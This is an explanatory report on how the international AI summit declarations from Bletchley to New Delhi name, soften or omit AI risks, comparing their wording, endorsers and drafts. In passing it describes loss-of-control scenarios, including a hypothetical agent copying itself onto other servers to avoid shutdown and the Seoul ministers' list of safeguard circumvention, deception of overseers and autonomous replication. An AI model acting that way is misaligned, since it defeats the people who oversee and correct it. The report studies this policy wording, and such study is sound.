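# How international AI summit declarations name, soften or omit risks

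## What are the AI summits, and what does a summit declaration commit anyone to?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence, joined by AI companies and researchers. The British government convened the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, north of London. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. At every summit so far, governments have endorsed at least one joint text. The official titles vary (declaration, statement, ministerial statement), but "summit declaration" here refers to all of them. The texts are short, none is a treaty, and they differ a good deal in how they treat the dangers of AI. In 2023 governments wrote of possible catastrophic harm, while in 2026 a much larger group endorsed a text that does not contain the word "risk".

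| Date | Host | Official title | Text that governments endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea (co-chair: United Kingdom) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (co-chair: India) | AI Action Summit | Paris statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
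| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | None yet |

Countries volunteer to host the summits. The Swiss Federal Council had already prepared the 2027 summit in close collaboration with India and secured the money when it confirmed its interest in January 2026, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting (*AI Summit 2027*, 2026). There the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the next summit, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

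According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the summits have three purposes for governments: to share evidence across international divides, to announce their own projects, and to bring their domestic rules closer together. He hoped that agreements on domestic rules would gradually harden into standards, much as the first modest nuclear safeguards did in the late 1950s, but the summit declarations are still far from being such standards.

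### How governments make a declaration

The host government drafts a text, other governments comment on it, and those that accept the result are listed as supporters. Most of this happens in private, but the files of the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments meet, show how one participant dealt with the Paris statement as it was being prepared.

According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the European Commission told member states in November 2024 that it intended to endorse the outcome of the Paris summit, and on 2 December it obtained authority to negotiate. It showed drafts to national delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments, and delivered a revised final version on 4 February. On 5 February, the Council's secretariat sent out its *Written procedure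 to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked member states to vote YES or NO on authorising the endorsement by noon the next day. Governments could attach a statement, but the form gave no option to propose amendments. After two extensions of the deadline, every delegation had voted in favour by 7:09 pm on 6 February, according to the secretariat's *End of written procedure* (2025).

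The Commission said from the start that the Paris text would be a "non-binding instrument". Fortune, in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), also described the New Delhi declaration as nonbinding, though both the United States and China backed it. Parliaments don't ratify such texts, courts don't enforce them, and endorsers don't have to report on what they have done since. France also limited the Paris statement to civil uses of AI in a footnote to the Élysée's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and noted there that earlier summits had done the same.

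Belfield pointed out that the summit series also has no permanent secretariat, so whichever government is hosting supplies one. He proposed a permanent body that would carry work over from one summit to the next and check whether companies were keeping their promises. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the Swiss government had appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former CERN director-general, as its delegate for the 2027 summit. NDTV (2026) reported that Albert Rosti, a member of that government, said Switzerland wants stable and effective processes for the international dialogue, which suggests that the host is at least aware of the gap.

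An endorsement is therefore only a political commitment, though others can later hold a government to the words it endorsed. Governments do seem to take this commitment seriously, since some have refused to make it. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign in Paris, and a British spokesperson complained of too little practical clarity on global governance, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

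Many of the documents that come out of a summit are not declarations. At Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to publish policies on how they would handle dangerous capabilities in their models. These commitments are the companies' own, and in the Seoul Declaration the leaders only "note" them. Hosts also write documents in their own name. After Bletchley, the UK government published the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) as its own account of the discussions, and the other participants did not endorse it line by line as they had the declaration.

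The UK issued a second document as chair on the same day. *Safety Testing* (2023) is officially a chair's statement of session outcomes, although it looks like a joint agreement between states and companies. It records a session in which leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from ten businesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, was in neither group. Belfield described this as a twin track, with a large circle that includes China and a smaller one of American allies, in which more detailed agreements are possible.

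### The risks, and a scale for naming them

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. For example, a person with no training in chemistry might ask a chatbot for step-by-step help making a toxic gas.

Loss of control means an AI system acts outside human oversight in ways people cannot readily stop or correct. An example would be a software agent that copied itself onto another company's servers to avoid being switched off.

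An accident happens when a system fails at its job even though nobody meant harm and its operators still control it. For example, a hospital program might miss a tumour on a scan, so the patient goes home untreated.

Social harms build up through widespread use, without any single attacker or dramatic breakdown. If thousands of employers use the same hiring program and it marks down older applicants, a whole generation may find it harder to get work.

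These kinds of risk overlap. A faked video of a candidate is misuse by whoever made it, and it becomes a social harm once voters stop believing real footage. Misuse and loss of control are especially linked to "frontier AI", the Bletchley endorsers' term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. Such models can do things that their developers did not foresee, so both risks are hard to rule out in advance.

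This report uses its own unofficial naming scale to compare how clearly governments have written about these dangers. The scale has four grades, each shown here with an invented sentence.

| Grade | What the endorsers put into words | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The danger and how it arises | "An AI model could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent." |
| Domain | Only the field in which the danger lies | "We are concerned about the risks of AI in chemistry." |
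| General | "Risks", without saying which | "We will work together to address the risks of AI." |
| Absent | No danger | "AI should be trustworthy and should benefit everyone." |

A call for trustworthy AI implies that AI might turn out to be untrustworthy, but it gets the lowest grade because it doesn't specify what would go wrong or for whom. Each grade applies to only one danger, since governments may be specific about weapons in a text that doesn't mention jobs.

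The scale measures only wording. Endorsers could describe the nerve agent in detail without committing to any action, and they could also commit to a great deal of action on "risks" they never identify.

### From "resolve" to "take note"

How strongly a declaration commits its endorsers depends largely on its verbs. Governments have not published a ranking of commitment verbs for the summits, so the order below is based on ordinary diplomatic usage.

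"Resolve" comes first because governments that resolve to do something present it as a joint decision already taken. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses the verb four times. On frontier AI, the endorsers wrote that "we resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". But all four uses concern cooperation, research or dialogue, and the declaration qualifies action on the risks with the words "as appropriate".

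"Plan" is a weaker verb, since a plan may change. The ministers at Seoul wrote that "we plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia on risk thresholds, meaning stated levels of capability or danger at which a developer or government must act. They wanted to identify the point at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe unless somebody reduced them. The weaker verb looks deliberate, because in the paragraph just before, the same ministers "resolve" to work together on future scientific reports about AI risk. But the plan was in one respect firmer than anything in the Bletchley text, because it included a date. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit.

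Governments that "recognize" something state an opinion. The New Delhi endorsers wrote that "we recognize the importance of security in AI systems". An endorser that then did nothing about security would not contradict that sentence.

"Take note" is the weakest of the four, since a government that takes note of a document acknowledges its existence but need not approve of it. In the New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsers take note of something six times. One of these is a charter on wider access to AI resources, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, and "resolve" and "plan" do not occur at all. Its firmest phrase is probably the closing one, in which the endorsers "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", though this specifies little for them to do.

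Another common verb, "encourage", falls outside the ranking because governments use it for actions they want others to take. At Bletchley, they encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. In practice, these actors were mainly the developers, who had not endorsed the text.

### Why the number of endorsers varies

Reports of the same summit often give different totals, partly because governments join late and partly because nobody has settled who counts.

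Counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers differ mostly because some joined late. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February 2026, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later the news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), gave the total as 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The list on the Indian Ministry of External Affairs website now has 92 entries: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency that finances farming in poorer countries. New Zealand also joined the earlier Bletchley Declaration late, on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

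The counts of Paris signatories are harder to reconcile. *Paris Summit* (Brussels Times, 2025) reported 58 countries. *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), from the Algerian broadcaster AL24 News, gave 61 and cited the Élysée. CSIS also gave 61 but described them as "countries and regional blocs". The list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 names: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's first list, dated 11 February, had 73 lines. It included Estonia twice, omitted Cambodia, and mixed governments with the OECD, several campaign groups and a company, Hugging Face. The figure of 61 may come from counting Estonia twice among the 60 names, but this is a guess.

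The totals also overstate how much the group of endorsers has grown. The original Bletchley list named the European Union and 28 countries, only six of which were EU members. The Paris and New Delhi lists named all 27 members as well as the EU itself. Of the 64 states on the New Delhi list that were missing from the original Bletchley list, 21 belong to the EU, which had endorsed the first declaration as a bloc.

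## Which risks does each declaration name, and which does it leave out?

Governments endorsed five short texts at the first four summits, two of them at Seoul. The ministers at Seoul described the risks from weapons and loss of control more precisely than the Bletchley declaration had, but they dropped several other dangers. The Paris statement mostly covers different problems. The New Delhi declaration is the only one that contains almost nothing about what could go wrong.

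### Bletchley: everyday worries and frontier worries

The declaration that the UK government published has separate paragraphs on AI in daily life and AI at the frontier. On daily life, the endorsers wrote that AI poses "significant risks" in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. They welcomed "the recognition that" a list of matters "needs to be addressed", including fairness, accountability, human oversight, "ethics", "bias mitigation" and privacy. They didn't describe anyone losing a home or a job because of a faulty program. Nearly every item on the list is either a good thing that AI could damage or a remedy, and bias is the only fault named. Readers have to work out the dangers for themselves, which is easy for privacy and much harder for "ethics".

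The same paragraph is clearer about faked content. The endorsers noted "unforeseen risks" from the capability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", so a reader can tell what might go wrong and what would cause it. The word "unforeseen" fits poorly, because the endorsers were already describing the risk.

The endorsers named two sources of danger from frontier AI: "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it, so "issues of control" seems to mean that a system might pursue something else and that people might fail to correct it. The endorsers attributed the danger partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes problems hard to predict.

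Endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify disinformation. The declaration also contains the strongest sentence in any of the five texts, which warns of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". No later declaration contains the word "catastrophic". The Bletchley text doesn't describe who would be harmed, on what scale or through what chain of events. It is also heavily hedged, with "potential" occurring three times and "may" twice in the paragraph that contains the warning.

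Besides chatbots, the paragraph covers "specific narrow AI" whose capabilities could cause harm and match those of the most advanced models. A program that only designs proteins could fit that description, which matters for the concern about biotechnology.

The twenty-eight countries and the EU also treated their list as unfinished. The first item on their agenda for frontier AI was "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern", so they planned to name more. Each country could also make its own "classifications and categorisations of risk", where appropriate, to suit its circumstances and laws. They agreed that some dangers were serious without agreeing on how to rank them.

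The declaration does not mention chemical weapons, warfare, the power that a few companies might gain, or the electricity that AI consumes. It mentions energy and climate only as fields where AI could help. It lists employment among the areas where AI poses risks, but does not say whether the risk is unfair hiring or lost jobs.

### Seoul: general leaders, specific ministers

The leaders' text from Seoul is much vaguer than the one from Bletchley. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it with its annex and the ministers' statement. The leaders wrote of "the broad range of risks from AI" and "the benefits and risks of AI" without specifying what either phrase covered. They used "risk" only twice more, both times in "risk-based", which describes regulation that gets stricter as the danger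 grows. They also called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", whereas the first summit was named for safety alone.

The annex, on cooperation in safety science, is slightly more concrete. It mentions "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" as something governments might do together, but doesn't specify which harms.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued a day after the leaders' text, is far more specific and has separate paragraphs on weapons and on human oversight. All ten of the leaders' countries endorsed it too, so a difference of opinion can't explain why the leaders' text was more general. Presumably the governments expected leaders to set a direction and ministers to fill in the details.

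The ministers' paragraph 1.3 concerns AI models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, as well as the means of delivering them. It supplies nearly everything that was missing at Bletchley by identifying the attacker, the attacker's aim and the AI model's contribution. The qualifier "meaningfully" is important because a chatbot that repeats a page from a school chemistry book gives no meaningful help, while one that corrects a failed synthesis might.

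The ministers' wording covers only non-state actors, so it excludes a government that uses AI in its own weapons programme. On governments, the ministers only affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, including the two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. They also cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. They didn't mention nuclear weapons. The opening summary of the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, uses the broader term "malicious actors", though its notes quote the exact phrase the ministers agreed.

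Paragraph 1.4 turns to loss of control. The ministers recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The two nouns cover different things: capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. They then listed how evasion might happen:

- "safeguard circumvention", where a model gets around the limits that its developer has set;
- "manipulation and deception", where it misleads the people who are supposed to supervise it;
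- "autonomous replication and adaptation", where it copies and changes itself without explicit human approval.

Later wording replaced Bletchley's "issues of control" with a description of behaviour. A laboratory could test whether a model copies itself to another server much more easily than it could test for "issues of control".

The ministers described these risks in exact language but used one of the weaker commitment verbs, writing that they "recognize that such severe risks could be posed". They didn't define "severe" and left the thresholds for later work. They asked for more data on highly agentic models, which can carry out long tasks on their own, but in the meantime accepted "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems.

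Some of Bletchley's concerns also disappeared at Seoul. Neither Seoul text contains the words "cybersecurity", "disinformation" or "bias". "Deception" appears, but it refers to a model deceiving its overseers, not a faked video deceiving voters. The ministers covered these dangers only in general terms, by calling it "imperative to guard against" the "full spectrum of AI risks".

The ministers added a risk to the environment. They encouraged developers to consider their "potential environmental footprint such as energy and resource consumption", and recommended low-power chips and cleaner data centres. The South Korean minister, Lee Jong-Ho, was blunter in the UK government's press release, warning of "global negative impacts on energy and the environment" from the spread of AI. On jobs, the ministers wrote about retraining as a way to raise productivity and didn't suggest that anyone might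 be out of work.

China is not on the ministers' list of endorsers. The UK government reported that China "participated in-person" and joined the discussions on safety, but did not mention that it had not endorsed the text. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, China did not rule out joining later texts and later signed in Paris. Brazil and Ireland, which, like China, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

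China, one of the two leading AI powers, has endorsed three of the five texts, none of which contains the word "weapon". It did not endorse the ministers' statement, which has the most specific wording in the series. The weapons paragraph may not be the reason, because the statement also included plans for cooperation between AI safety institutes and for shared thresholds, and China might have objected to any of these.

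### Paris: one risk and several issues

The Paris endorsers used the word "risk" once, in a pledge to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency. "Information integrity" is diplomatic language for whether people can rely on what they read, see and hear. The term refers to what disinformation threatens, so the endorsers didn't have to mention fakes or anyone who makes them.

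The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", also the name internet companies give to the departments that deal with abuse on their platforms. Just before it, the endorsers commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". They neither repeated nor disowned any of the dangers those summits had identified. A government that wanted to hold Paris endorsers to the earlier wording could cite this passage, but it would be weak support.

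The endorsers gave energy and jobs more space than information integrity, but treated them as subjects for study. They reported discussing "issues related to AI and energy" and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency. They claimed that this discussion was a first for a summit. It may have been the first to include companies and campaigners, but the ministers at Seoul had already mentioned energy consumption in a text. On employment, the endorsers saw a need for more "shared knowledge on the impacts of AI in the job market" and planned a network of observatories to anticipate changes in workplaces and training. An "impact" can be good or bad, and they didn't say which they expected.

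The governments also listed "avoiding market concentration" among the conditions for innovation. This is the only place in the five texts where they acknowledged that a few firms might come to dominate AI. They were concerned with competition between companies, and didn't mention that a company or a government might use AI to gain political control.

At Bletchley, governments called it "especially urgent" to understand the potential risks of frontier models. In Paris, they instead stressed "the need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" and help developing countries build AI capacity. The Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* complained that "you had to squint to find anything safety related" in the statement. That criticism is fair for frontier AI, but less fair for the problems of work, energy and market power, on which the Bletchley endorsers had written little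 or nothing.

A footnote in the Élysée's version further limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only". Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) prints it as a note above the first paragraph, but the copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website leaves it out.

The footnote describes the limit as "in line with the approach of previous Summits", but neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain such a clause in the versions that the UK government and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published. The closest wording is in the Seoul texts, where governments several times restricted a sentence to "commercially or publicly available" AI, or used a similar phrase. That wording would exclude a system an army built for itself. The French hosts may have had it in mind, or they may have meant an unwritten understanding among the delegations.

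The statement's limit to civil applications also fits poorly with its paragraph on governance, where the endorsers call for reflection on respect for "humanitarian law". Humanitarian law governs armed conflict and has little to do with civil applications.

Some governments at the Paris summit addressed military AI in a statement separate from the main one. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, this statement, one of three issued at the summit, called for restrictions on fully autonomous military systems and for human oversight in warfare. Only 26 countries backed it. Another, on work, encouraged safeguards for workers' rights and against bias in hiring and management systems, and went further on both subjects than the main statement did. The United States and the United Kingdom signed none of the three. Britain objected to the main statement partly because, in its view,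 the text did not adequately address national security.

### New Delhi: "potential security aspects"

In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the New Delhi declaration comes closest to stating a risk under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the endorsers noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments had written that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". The two sentences are so similar that the New Delhi drafters probably worked from the older one, though nothing in the text confirms it. The New Delhi sentence refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks", omits the actions, and uses "remains important" instead of "especially urgent".

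The phrase "security aspects" is vague. It could refer to hackers who steal a model, criminals who use one to attack a power grid, terrorists or armies, and an aspect isn't necessarily a bad thing. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, observed that the declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety", and that it steers the response towards voluntary measures, technical tools and shared guidance. Her quotation slightly overstates the text, because she writes that the security aspects remain important, while the endorsers said only that understanding them remains important.

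The adjectives that governments attach to AI also changed slightly. At Seoul and Paris, governments wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". At New Delhi, they wanted it to be "secure, trustworthy and robust", and the declaration doesn't use the word "safe" anywhere.

The New Delhi declaration also omits everyday concerns that were in the Bletchley text, including bias, privacy, disinformation and human rights. It names neither present harms nor future catastrophes, though campaigners and researchers often argue about which of the two governments should put first. It also doesn't refer to Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, so it lacks even the indirect link to earlier wording that the Paris statement had kept.

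Energy is the exception. The endorsers recognised "the growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and stressed the importance of efficient systems. This plainly acknowledges a downside of AI, and it is firmer than anything in Paris, where governments had only discussed "issues". On jobs, the endorsers wrote about skills and reskilling to prepare people for an economy driven by AI, but did not suggest that some people might end up worse off.

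The endorsers left out the word "risks", but Stuart Russell, a computing expert who campaigns for AI safety, used it in calling for binding law to build on their commitments. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential", but he wanted countries to add laws so that AI would not impose "unacceptable risks" on their peoples, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

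Of the 27 states whose ministers endorsed the paragraphs on weapons and evasion at Seoul, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did the European Union. A change of signatories therefore does not explain the change in wording. India endorsed the ministers' statement less than two years before it hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration contained no language on either subject.

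### Ten dangers in five texts

The naming scale makes the comparison more orderly, but two of its grades need a firmer rule. The "domain" grade applies only when endorsers single out a field as one where AI causes trouble, where its effects need watching or where something needs protection. A field they mention only as a place for progress doesn't count.

The Bletchley and Seoul declarations refer broadly to AI's risks. That phrase could include any risk they don't name, so each of those is graded "general". The Paris and New Delhi declarations have no such phrase, so a risk they don't mention is graded "absent".

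| Danger | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Domain | General | Specific | Absent | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Domain | General | General | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Specific | General | Specific | Absent | Absent |
| Disinformation | Specific | General | General | Domain | Absent |
| Bias | Domain | General | General | Absent | Absent |
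| Privacy | Domain | Domain | Domain | Absent | Absent |
| Jobs | Domain | General | General | Domain | Absent |
| Energy use | General | General | Specific | Domain | Domain |
| Concentration of power | General | General | General | Domain | Absent |
| Military use | General | General | General | Absent | Absent |

The Bletchley Declaration names seven of the ten risks, counting any it identifies only by field, which is more than any other text. The Seoul ministerial statement and the Paris statement name four each, but only energy use appears in both. From Seoul to Paris, coverage of weapons and runaway systems fell sharply, while coverage of work and market power improved modestly.

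No declaration is graded above "general" for military use. If the Paris footnote is right that earlier summits also covered only civil AI, the three "general" grades in that row should be "absent".

The Bletchley entry for biological weapons is the hardest in the table to classify. The endorsers wrote of "intentional misuse", and two sentences later said they were especially concerned by "such risks" in biotechnology. Most people would take deliberate misuse of AI in biotechnology to mean a biological weapon. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a paper on AI security policy and technology, reads the declaration this way, giving cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse. If informed readers could tell what the endorsers meant, the entry could arguably be classified as "specific".

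But the endorsers didn't write "weapon". "Such risks" also refers back to issues of control, so the sentence covers both a planned attack and an organism that escapes from a laboratory after an AI system's error. They named no attacker and didn't describe how a model would help one. A government that endorsed the sentence could later claim that it meant laboratory safety, and nobody could refute this from the text. It could not defend the same claim if it had endorsed the Seoul ministers' paragraph. The grade is therefore "domain", even though the drafters very likely had weapons in mind. For chemical weapons alone it would fall to "general", because the Bletchley text doesn't mention chemistry.

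A few other grades are open to argument:

- **Loss of control at Bletchley** gets "specific" because the endorsers tied the danger to alignment and to capabilities that nobody fully understands. A stricter reader could object that "issues of control" doesn't describe an event, and give it "domain".
- **Privacy in the Seoul leaders' declaration** rests on a single word in a list of things to protect.
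- **Energy use at New Delhi** gets "domain" because the endorsers described AI's rising demand but not what would follow from it, such as shortages or emissions. The Seoul ministers at least wrote of an environmental footprint.
- **Cyberattack at New Delhi** would rise to "domain" if "security in AI systems" meant protection from hackers. That reading is possible, but the endorsers didn't make it clear enough for the higher grade.

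The results also depend on the choice of these ten rows. An eleventh row, for the risk that poorer countries will lack access to AI, would show hardly any decline. The Bletchley declaration refers to "bridging the digital divide", both Seoul texts and the Paris statement use similar phrases, and the New Delhi declaration has a section on access to AI resources. Rows for surveillance, nuclear weapons or harm to children would show nothing above "general", since none of the five texts mentions them.

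### Counting "risk", "harm" and "safety"

Word counts are a cruder measure, but anyone can check them. The figures below exclude titles, headings, footnotes, annexes and lists of endorsers. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and "harm" includes "harmful". One column counts both "safe" and "safety", but not "safeguard". The lengths are approximate.

| Text | Length in words | "Risk" | "Harm" | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" per 1,000 words |
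|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 18 | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Seoul leaders | 682 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Seoul ministers | 1,771 | 22 | 0 | 25 | 12 |
| Paris | 793 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Other word counts differ slightly, but not enough to affect the pattern. The Deccan Herald column gives the Paris statement 799 words. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) gives that declaration about 1,300, probably because its count includes the title and the list of countries.

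The Paris statement is longer than the Seoul leaders' declaration but uses "risk" only a quarter as many times, so length doesn't explain the drop. "Harm" was rare from the start, and after Bletchley it appears only in the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, which the table leaves out.

The word "safety" stayed in the declarations longer than "risk" did. It still appears in the Paris declaration, partly because governments can support safety without stating what threatens it. But two of its six uses there are in lists of adjectives, and another is in the name of the Bletchley summit.

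Counting the word "risk" is misleading for the two most detailed texts. The Bletchley Declaration uses it more often, relative to length, than the ministers' statement, although the ministers described weapons and loss of control far more precisely. A drafter can repeat "risks" in every paragraph without identifying one, and a sentence about nerve agents would add at most one to the count.

Some of the counted words also have nothing to do with the dangers of AI. One of the ministers' 22 uses of "risk" refers to disasters and accidents that AI might protect people from, and one of their 25 uses of "safe" or "safety" is in "social safety nets". The search misses the environmental footprint in the ministers' text, market concentration in the Paris statement and AI's demand for energy at New Delhi, because governments described them without using any of the words in the table.

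## Why did the wording on risk change between summits?

Governments rarely explain why they dropped a word from a declaration, so the best evidence comes from drafts. Pre-summit drafts of the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts are now public. The British hosts began with strong language in their draft for Bletchley, and parts of it were weakened before governments endorsed the text. The French and Indian drafts contained very little about danger that could be weakened.

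### Bletchley lost the word "dangerous"

Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted from a draft of the Bletchley Declaration dated 16 October 2023, about two weeks before the summit. The UK had sent the draft to attendees and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Several of the quoted phrases later changed.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text |
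|---|---|---|
| Scale of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where the harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI | "dangerous capabilities" | "capabilities that cause harm" |
| The most powerful systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
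| Loss of control | AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The best-known phrase barely changed. It kept "catastrophic" and replaced "significant" with "serious", which is if anything stronger. But in all four places where Milligan and Deutsch quoted "dangerous", the final text uses a milder expression. The change in the second row of the table is the oddest, because a capability can be significant without being bad.

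The wording on loss of control changed more. The October draft described AI systems that might try to gain influence at people's expense, which a reader who knows nothing about AI can picture. The final phrase uses the technical term "alignment" without describing what a misaligned system would do. The draft also presented misuse and loss of control as the most significant frontier risks, whereas the endorsers wrote only that "substantial risks may arise" from them. The draft is clearly "specific" on the naming scale, while the final wording is borderline.

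Milligan and Deutsch's article predates these changes, so it can't show who asked for them. The European Commission is unlikely to have requested the last one, because it wanted the agreement to fit the EU's own legislation, including attention to cyberattacks and to advanced systems escaping human control. The negotiators still kept the warning of catastrophe, and both the United States and China endorsed it.

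### Paris and New Delhi began with little about danger

Transformer's *Leaked* published a full draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened. The draft's only sentence on risk was about information integrity, and governments later endorsed that sentence unchanged. The draft already omitted weapons and loss of control.

The version of the Élysée's statement that the Council of the European Union sent to delegations on 7 February is nearly identical to the leaked January version, except for one sentence in the paragraph on governance. In January, participants were to "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums that deal with AI governance. In the February copy, they claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final statement dropped the mapping and returned to the January wording. This made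 the statement slightly less substantial, because a mapping would have been joint work that others could ask to see, but the change did not concern any particular danger. The February copy also has a footnote on civil uses of AI that is missing from the leaked version, though it may have been lost in copying.

The security wording in the New Delhi declaration was also in place at least eleven days before India released the text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft that the Council's secretariat circulated on 10 February. That draft already included the phrase "potential security aspects", all ten uses of "voluntary" and all six of "take note", and the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" were already absent.

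The cover note describes that draft as "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, which may have included the word "risk". An earlier draft is also missing from the Paris evidence. The Commission had shown it to member states on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump took office, and a comparison with it would provide much better evidence about American influence than the leaked draft does. The later drafts do show that governments didn't remove a list of dangers in the final days before either summit.

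### The American and British refusals

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the Paris statement, apparently for very different reasons. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in the Times that the US had made it a condition that the statement not mention existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations.

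The final text met only the first condition. Participants still promoted "an international discussion on AI and environment" and cited UN General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. The US then didn't sign, as one would expect if the Times was right. But the report doesn't show that American pressure removed existential risk from the statement. None of the earlier declarations had used the term, and the draft of 30 January contained nothing close to it.

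CSIS gave a similar account of the American objections, but also listed the references to inclusivity and diversity among them. According to RUSI, many observers guessed that this language was part of the reason for the refusal. Transformer had predicted before the summit that it would cause trouble. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the meeting that he was not there to talk about AI safety, then attacked burdensome regulation. A stronger passage on catastrophic risk probably would not have won him over.

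The British government, by contrast, objected that the statement contained too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately answer the harder questions about national security. A less flattering explanation is that Britain didn't want to break with Washington. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that if the US declined, the UK "should strongly consider also declining". Both motives may have played a part, but Britain's behaviour in 2026, described below, gives its official reasons some support.

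A year later in New Delhi, the US endorsed the declaration. The day before India released it, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The endorsement is fairly easy to reconcile with that statement, because the declaration does not set up any global governance.

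The draft of 10 February came close to meeting all three conditions that the Times had reported a year earlier. It didn't mention existential risk or the United Nations. It mentioned the environment only in terms of AI's demand for energy and natural resources, and proposed efficiency as the response. It also left out the words "inclusive" and "diversity", which had reportedly annoyed the Americans in Paris. India may have written the text with Washington in mind, or its own preferences may have suited the US better than France's had. The Indian government said it had delayed the release by a day to collect as many signatures as possible.

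### Did France change course before the United States did?

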